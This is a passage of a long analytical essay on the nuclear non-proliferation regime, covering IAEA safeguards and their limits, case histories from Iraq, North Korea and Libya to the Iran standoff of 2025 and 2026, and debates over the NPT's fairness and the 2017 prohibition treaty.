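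Critics have made this point for decades. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* credits a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT with explaining the problem at plutonium plants in simple terms. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the IAEA still could not be confident of detecting the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants before someone could make a weapon, and called for a halt to the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

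The main answer to the critics is that accounting is only one layer of the system. Someone diverting plutonium has to falsify the books, get the material past cameras and radiation detectors, and then process it somewhere. Krawec attributes the system's success to this overlap between methods. The IAEA claims to give only "credible assurances", since absolute ones are impossible, and it expects the risk of early detection to deter governments from diverting material.

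This is a good reason to think that a diversion would be riskier than the arithmetic alone suggests, but the arithmetic still holds. A camera cannot show that 8 kilograms have left as a dilute solution in a waste pipe, and nobody can reliably quantify deterrence. The difficulty is worst in large plutonium plants, which very few countries without nuclear weapons have. Counting the fuel works much better at the reactors that make up most of the world's nuclear industry.

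### Looking for undeclared sites

These checks cover only plants that the IAEA knows about. A government could leave its declared material alone and build a second, secret supply. According to lecture slides from 2004 on MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional inspections were designed to detect only one of several routes to a bomb, the diversion of material from declared plants.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA had always had a legal duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but it lacked information about sites beyond those declared and regular access to them. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the end of the early NPT stage of safeguards to 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well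 as correct, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country may choose to sign.

A country with an Additional Protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, certain waste, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* describes inspectors' greater authority to investigate undeclared activities as the protocol's main innovation. The protocol still does not let inspectors search the country at will.

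Environmental sampling makes these visits far more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in each particle reflects how the material was made. If a plant has declared only 5 percent enrichment and the swab contains particles enriched to 60 percent, the operator has to explain the difference. The cause may be innocent, such as dust that second-hand equipment carried from its previous site, so a swab result often leads to further investigation and is seldom conclusive by itself.

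Analysts in Vienna search for suspicious sites from a distance. They buy commercial satellite images, which can show new buildings, cooling equipment or unusual security, but not what happens indoors. They also use a database of news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. According to Krawec, software collects new entries twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance, then an analyst responsible for the country keeps or discards each one. Some governments also volunteer information, for example on exports of uranium ore concentrate.

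For a country with both agreements, the IAEA can eventually reach what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. It can then make fewer routine inspections there, which saves money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center worries that this approach may draw effort away from basic accounting. The concern is reasonable for large bulk plants, where a country's good record does not reduce the measurement error.

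### Exports

Inspectors have an easier job if fewer countries can buy the equipment for a secret plant. The NPT restricts such exports but does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of members began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a "trigger list" of items whose export would require safeguards.

India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that this was not enough. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries, including some outside the treaty, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. The guidelines ask suppliers to be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing technology and to require buyers to guard what they receive and not resell it freely. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list in 1992 for dual-use goods that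 can help build a centrifuge or a bomb, such as precision machine tools and very strong metals. It also made comprehensive safeguards a general condition for buying goods on the first list.

Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. They are not a treaty, and the IAEA has no part in the group's work. Members decide by consensus, and in 2008 they exempted India from the comprehensive safeguards requirement, although the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. Export controls make a secret programme harder to carry out and give customs officers and intelligence agencies something to look for, but they are less effective against a country that can make the parts itself.

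### Theft

Safeguards are a check on governments, while protecting nuclear material from criminals and terrorists is each government's own responsibility. The main treaty on this protection is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987. It originally required security measures, such as guards and restricted access, only for material in international transport, with stricter rules for more dangerous material. Members must also make nuclear theft and smuggling crimes, and either prosecute suspects or extradite them.

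An amendment to the convention, in force since 2016, requires countries to protect nuclear material in use, storage and transport within their borders, and to protect nuclear plants from sabotage. The IAEA publishes recommendations and sends advisers to governments that ask for them, but nobody inspects members' security under the convention. The convention also doesn't cover military stocks.

### The system in 2025

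The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 satellite images. The checks covered more than 1,400 nuclear plants and other locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the IAEA's annual report by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. That averages about two visits per location, though plants that handle nuclear material in bulk need many more than a small research reactor.

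Sada El-Balad puts the number of countries under safeguards at 190 in 2025. Madden's figure for July 2026 is 192, and the difference fits the European Union's report that Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force that year. Of the 190, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA could say very different things about them:

| Countries with comprehensive agreements, 2025 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
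|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol in force | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Outdated version of the protocol for countries with little nuclear material | 11 | No conclusion |

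The remaining country is Iran, where the IAEA could not reach a conclusion about material it had previously verified at several sites. The 11 countries in the last row have little or no declared nuclear material, and their agreements follow an old version that suspends most of the usual checks. The IAEA (2025) stopped drawing conclusions about these countries because it had offered them a stricter version two decades earlier.

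The IAEA gave its full assurance for 75 countries, well under half of those it covered. For another 95, it vouched only for the material their governments had declared. Most of those 95 are not under suspicion, and many have very little nuclear industry, but a clean report on declared material cannot rule out a hidden plant. The European Union therefore considers the Additional Protocol indispensable and treats it, together with a comprehensive agreement, as the current standard of verification, but countries can still decline to sign it. Funding is another limit. Madden quotes Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, as saying that its work has never been under greater financial strain.

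## How far did the NPT stop states from building the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, which gives a rough measure of how far the weapons might have spread. In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had exploded a device but did not yet have an arsenal. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and sent them to Russia.

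The spread of nuclear weapons has also slowed. Six countries built their first bomb in the 25 years before the NPT came into force in 1970, counting Israel, which probably had one by 1967. Four have done so in the 56 years since. India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty when they built theirs. North Korea was a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

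But Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline. He wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could build a bomb may also never have wanted one. If he overestimated the demand, the NPT does not explain the whole gap between 20 and nine.

### Did joining make a difference?

NPT members have started far fewer nuclear weapons programmes than non-members, but this proves little by itself, because countries that do not want a bomb lose nothing by joining. A treaty with no effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten of 100 countries want a bomb, and four of those ten join the treaty along with the 90 others. If half of the countries that want a bomb then start a programme, whether or not they joined, there will be two programmes among the 94 members (2 percent) and three among the six non-members (50 percent).

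The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They followed countries year by year and used each one's wider record of treaty commitments to estimate how inclined it was to join the NPT. They then compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to sign. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up when Fuhrmann and Lupu varied the test.

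The size of the effect is harder to establish than its direction, because nuclear weapons programmes are so rare. If 150 countries could start a programme and, without a treaty, one did so every five years, each country's risk would be 1 in 750 a year. A treaty that halved this risk would prevent five programmes in 50 years, so a few disputed cases could change the estimate a great deal.

The correction also accounts better for how readily a country joins treaties in general than for a change of mind about the bomb. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes that worried their neighbours. After both had returned to civilian rule, they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so membership confirmed a decision they had already made.

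Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but that the threat of them deterred other countries from starting one. He used global data from 1950 to 2000 and compiled a list of cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. After the laws passed, countries that relied heavily on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start a programme. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had less to lose, which is why sanctions have such a poor record once imposed.

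Miller's finding makes the treaty's own effect harder to judge, because the United States also pressed the states that depended on it to join the NPT. Some of the restraint that appears to come from membership may come from American power. But the United States could apply pressure more easily when inspectors supplied evidence of cheating and most governments had already agreed that it was illegitimate for another state to build the bomb.

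### Alliances, cost, export controls and force

The United States gave its allies a further reason to do without the bomb by promising to defend them with its own. That promise probably did more than the treaty to restrain West Germany and Japan. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance, and South Korea dropped it. Taiwan joined the NPT in 1970 but worked secretly on a bomb anyway. American officials made it shut down the work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States. Neither case shows that the treaty was enough by itself. Alliances were not always enough either, since Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO.

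Cost only partly explains why so few states have built the bomb. A weapons programme is a huge burden for a small economy, but Pakistan and North Korea were both poor and built the bomb despite export controls.

Bombing reactors has had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a slow and uncertain effort into a large secret one. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. According to a British statement to the IAEA's board (Farrey, *Syria*, 2026), the agency's questions about Syria's nuclear work stayed open for some fifteen years, and the government that replaced the Assad regime is now helping to answer them.

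### Iraq

Iraq had been an NPT member since 1969. After the attack on Osirak, its scientists secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium. The main one used giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared.

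After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the ceasefire terms let UN and IAEA inspectors go almost anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of the electromagnets away from a military site, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In 1995, the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law revealed that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to take safeguarded, highly enriched fuel from its research reactors and make a single bomb from it before the next inspection. The war ended that plan, and inspectors then destroyed the remaining equipment.

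In 1999 American officials told newspapers that US intelligence had used the UN inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, a damaging side effect of the inspections. In early 2003 the American government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of this, and the search after the American invasion proved the IAEA right.

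### South Africa

South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, using uranium from its own enrichment plant. It had not joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site in the Kalahari desert that South Africa had prepared for a nuclear test. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and they and other governments pressed South Africa to cancel the test. South Africa continued to make bombs in secret.

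President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle South Africa's bombs soon after he took office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government wanted to end its isolation. It was also preparing for talks that would lead to majority rule, and some observers suspect it did not want to leave the weapons to its successors. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after the dismantling, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

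IAEA inspectors then compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had withheld any. Inspectors can check a country's past this way if it opens its records and lets them question its staff. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove it had disarmed, but had little to do with the decision to disarm.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA analysed samples and concluded that there had been several. American satellite photographs also showed two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste that could reveal how much plutonium it had really separated. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites.

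North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the deal failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty at once, claiming it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and its sixth in 2017.

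The accounting worked well in North Korea, where inspectors caught the false declaration within months of their first visits, but the response failed. China opposed strong sanctions, and an attack would have risked retaliation against Seoul, which was within range of thousands of artillery pieces. North Korea accepted limits for as long as the deal seemed worthwhile, and no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it afterwards.

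### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and helped build its bomb programme with parts from European suppliers. From the late 1980s he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His associates had parts made in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai, so that each export looked fairly harmless by itself.

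Libya, an NPT member since 1975, was Khan's most ambitious customer. It ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb. IAEA inspectors did not find this programme. American and British intelligence agencies had people inside Khan's network, and in October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it allowed the Americans and British to remove the equipment. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in 2004. Pakistan's government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for several years.

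Libya had wanted relief from sanctions for years, and its nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb, so abandoning it was a smaller concession than it might seem. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion in which Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

### Israel, India and Pakistan

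India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the treaty gave no one a legal ground to punish them. Israel built its bomb using a reactor that France supplied in the late 1950s. It misled American visitors about the reactor's purpose in the 1960s and has never officially confirmed that it has weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years, and its allies did not impose sanctions over the weapons.

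India tested an explosive in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after further tests in 1998. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India, and tested its own within weeks of India's 1998 tests. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time the United States cut aid again in 1990, Pakistan could make a weapon. Pakistan's case fits Miller's argument because sanctions came too late to stop a programme that the government considered vital, and the threat of sanctions weakened when the United States had other priorities.

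### Iran until 2025

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and built its first centrifuges with the help of Khan's network. After an opposition group revealed secret sites in 2002, the IAEA began a long investigation, and its board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

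In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep only a small stock, and accept closer inspection. In return, the other countries would lift many of their sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. In November 2024, after the IAEA's board had criticised it again, Iran said that it would quadruple its monthly output of this material, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts.

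In a full assessment published in May 2025, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations at four undeclared sites but found no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June.

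### The strikes and the uncounted uranium

Murphy (2026) reports for Reuters, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The strikes also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium stock. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had checked all but 8 kilograms of this themselves.

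Iran's stock contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for one weapon. Iran would still have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade, but it has already removed more than 99 percent of the unwanted uranium-238, so a fairly small number of centrifuges could finish the enrichment.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, but did not explain them. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the stock survived, and diplomats say much of the most enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. Iran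 also has a fourth enrichment plant, which it declared only in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on steps to restart inspections. That same month, the Security Council reinstated six older resolutions, which require Iran to stop enrichment. When the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium in November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

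The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. News reports differ on whether nuclear sites were struck in this war. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* describes no "major strikes" on nuclear sites since June 2025, while Hürriyet Daily News reports strikes on nuclear facilities during the new war.

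The IAEA's June report gives strong evidence that an enrichment site came under attack again in 2026. On 3 March, IAEA analysts saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran reported further attacks on the Natanz site on 12 and 21 March, and later images showed damage to other buildings there that had no nuclear use. Later that month, a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, a material for certain reactors, was severely damaged. The visible damage at Natanz was limited, but satellite images cannot show the state of the underground halls, and inspectors have not been inside.

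### The referral and the dispute over inspections

The board's rules require it to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but it waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it voted to refer Iran by 23 votes to three, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out that the referral brings no new sanctions by itself, and that Russia or China could veto any that are proposed. Iran's foreign ministry called the decision unlawful and argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. That argument cannot apply to the June 2025 finding, which concerned undeclared work and was made before the attacks began.

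By November inspectors had returned only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran told the IAEA that talks on wider monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. In a statement to IAEA members, Iran asked whether the demand for immediate inspection of the bombed sites had any purpose other than gathering intelligence for another attack.

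Russia and China backed Iran in a joint statement. *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran, reports their claim that IAEA warnings preceded both rounds of attacks and that the attackers used the warnings as a justification. The three governments want an end to the attacks and threats, and credible guarantees against new ones, before full inspections resume.

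In a statement reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away and that the IAEA has long been ready to return. They also insisted that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement, and warned that the whole monitoring system would suffer if members could choose which obligations to meet.

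The Western governments have the stronger legal case, and the IAEA agrees with them that Iran may not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. But their reply does not really answer the worry that inspection reports could help attackers choose targets. The attackers already know where the bombed plants are, but they don't know where the uranium is now. The board has asked the IAEA to include that location in its reports, which go to member states including the United States and Israel. American use of the inspections in Iraq makes the worry more credible. But a country that wanted to hide material for a bomb would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the difference without an inspection.

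The IAEA has proposed "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return in stages, but neither side has moved far. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable, but did not name the attackers. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, President Trump said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

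Iran could also leave the NPT. In November, a senior member of its parliament said that legislators had already drafted withdrawal bills and would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. North Korea is the only country that has tried to leave. At the time, it still had to extract most of the plutonium for its bombs, whereas Iran may already have enough highly enriched uranium for about ten.

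## Is it fair that some states may keep the bomb?

Iran also has an older complaint about the NPT, which it shares with many governments that have never wanted a bomb. In May 2026 its delegate told the other members that the United States, Britain and France were plainly violating the treaty by refusing to eliminate their arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The charge that the treaty discriminates between its members has four steps:

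1. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member.
2. The other members accepted this in return for a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament.
3. The five have not kept the promise.
4. Members who do not get what they were promised are wronged, and may stop keeping their own side of the bargain.

### Does the treaty entitle five states to the bomb?

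The treaty defines the five nuclear-weapon states and sets rules for them, but it does not grant them a right to keep their weapons. Its defenders say it started from the situation in 1968, when the five already had the bomb and would have kept it without a treaty. Equal rules from the start would have meant either letting every state build bombs or making the five disarm at once, and the talks of 1946 had shown how unlikely disarmament was.

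The dividing line is still arbitrary. China tested its first bomb a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date, and India tested too late to qualify. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". *The 11th NPT Review Conference (2026) Was Doomed to Fail*, from the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, also traces the treaty's present troubles partly to inequalities in its original design.

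India never joined the treaty, so it never agreed to give anything up. The members did agree to the terms, but some of them depended on the United States, which pressed them to sign. Their consent matters, but it doesn't prove that the terms were fair. The promise of disarmament is important because an unequal arrangement is much easier to defend if it is temporary.

### Was disarmament part of the price?

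Christopher Ford, a US diplomat responsible for non-proliferation, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to pursue negotiations in good faith, but not to reach an agreement. He also argued that Article II, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, does not depend on Article VI. The treaty's wording supports him on both points.

The history gives this reading less support, because countries without the bomb insisted on Article VI during the negotiations. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London think tank BASIC, describes the treaty's obligations as interlocking and criticises governments for increasingly treating them as separate.

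The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court gave its advisory opinion in 1996. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, so the president's casting vote decided it. The Court said that threatening or using the weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

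The judges unanimously found an obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion, which goes further than Ford's reading. However, the opinion was advisory, so it bound nobody. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to get a binding judgment in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, so it did not decide whether anyone had broken the obligation.

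### Have the five kept their promise?

The best evidence in the nuclear states' favour is that the number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 in January 2026. The cuts came mostly from American and Russian arsenals, and many followed agreements between those two governments. This counts against the claim that Article VI achieved nothing. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the decline, but governments can keep their promise under Article VI even if they disarm for other reasons.

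The recent record is much worse. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) points out that reductions have stalled over the last decade, that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, and that some are enlarging them. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) adds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits with each other and that none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

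Each government blames the others. The United States says it has proposed talks among several powers on transparency, risk and nuclear testing, while Russia offered to keep the numerical limits of the expired New START treaty for another year. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Good faith is hard to judge from outside when every party can point to an offer or an excuse. But Article VI requires them to negotiate, and past cuts are a weak defence when nobody is negotiating.

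Members without the bomb gave up their main means of pressure when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. They could have renewed it for a fixed period and made the next renewal depend on progress on disarmament. In return for making it permanent, they obtained a set of disarmament goals, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

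The goals included a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished that treaty on time, but by Kimball's count nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, must still ratify it before it can enter into force. Another goal was a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but serious negotiations on it have never begun. Members added to these goals at later conferences, agreeing on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*).

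Renewing the treaty for a fixed term would also have been risky. If the five had not disarmed by the end of that term, members would have had to either renew the treaty anyway or let it lapse and face each other without it.

### What may the other members do about it?

A member wronged by the nuclear powers' failure to disarm is not necessarily free to build a bomb. Under the law of treaties, a country may suspend its obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every member. The lawyers who drafted this rule had disarmament treaties in mind. If one member secretly armed itself, its neighbours' position would change immediately. A failure to disarm is different because it leaves the other members facing the same five nuclear powers as when they joined.

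States that promise not to acquire the bomb also make that promise to every other member, including about 185 that have no nuclear weapons. If Brazil built a bomb in protest at American policy, for example, the main victim would be Argentina. When one of two rival neighbours builds a bomb, the other will probably follow, and both will then have paid for an arsenal and gained a nuclear-armed enemy. Each is better off if neither builds one, provided it can be confident about the other, and inspection gives some of that confidence.

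This is a strong reason to stay in the treaty, but it does not make the treaty fair, because people can benefit from an arrangement and still have a just complaint about its terms. The benefit is smallest for a country whose main enemy already has nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Russia later invaded it. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, have bombed Iran.

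Many members have therefore asked the five for a legally binding promise never to use nuclear weapons against them. The five would give up far less by making this promise than by disarming, so their refusal to make it in full is harder to excuse. The complaint of unfairness against the five is largely justified, but other members are still largely bound by their own obligations, because those obligations protect other countries that have done nothing wrong.

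### India's exemption

The charge of discrimination grew stronger in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The United States had agreed in 2005 to open civil nuclear trade with India and lobbied the other suppliers to allow it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. In exchange, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

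Supporters, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, thought some inspection in India was better than almost none. India was never going to disarm in exchange for reactor fuel, and unlike Khan's network, it had not sold bomb technology.

But NPT members had given up the bomb and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities to get this kind of nuclear trade, and India got it while keeping its weapons. India was also short of uranium, so importing fuel for its civilian reactors could free its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. From 2009 it blocked talks on a fissile material ban, partly because of the advantage it thought India had gained. The exemption did bring more reactors under inspection, but it also showed that a large and friendly country could stay outside the treaty, build the bomb and eventually receive most of the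 benefits of membership.

### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Many governments that had lost patience with Article VI wrote a treaty with the same rules for everyone. At the UN in July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

Under the treaty described in the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, or use or threaten to use them. They may not let another country station the weapons on their territory or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. They must help people harmed by nuclear use or testing in areas under their control. A nuclear-armed country can join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them on an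 agreed timetable.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join, saying the treaty ignored the security conditions that made them rely on nuclear deterrence. NATO members have stayed out too, since the alliance depends on American nuclear weapons and several members host them. Critics also object that the treaty's members have yet to designate the authority that would verify disarmament. This is a real gap, but filling it would hardly persuade the nuclear states to join, because verification would help them only after they had decided that they could live without the weapons.

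The treaty had 75 members at its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Members agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers, citing a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and wider French compensation for victims. The timing suggests she may be right, but neither step reduces the number of nuclear weapons.

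South Africa presided over the meeting. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said international tension was no reason to delay disarmament and cited his country's decision to destroy its own bombs (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). The example has limits, because South Africa disarmed just as the main threats it faced were receding.

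### The review conference of 2026

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four versions of a final document, but members failed to agree on one. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and this was the first time three had failed in a row.

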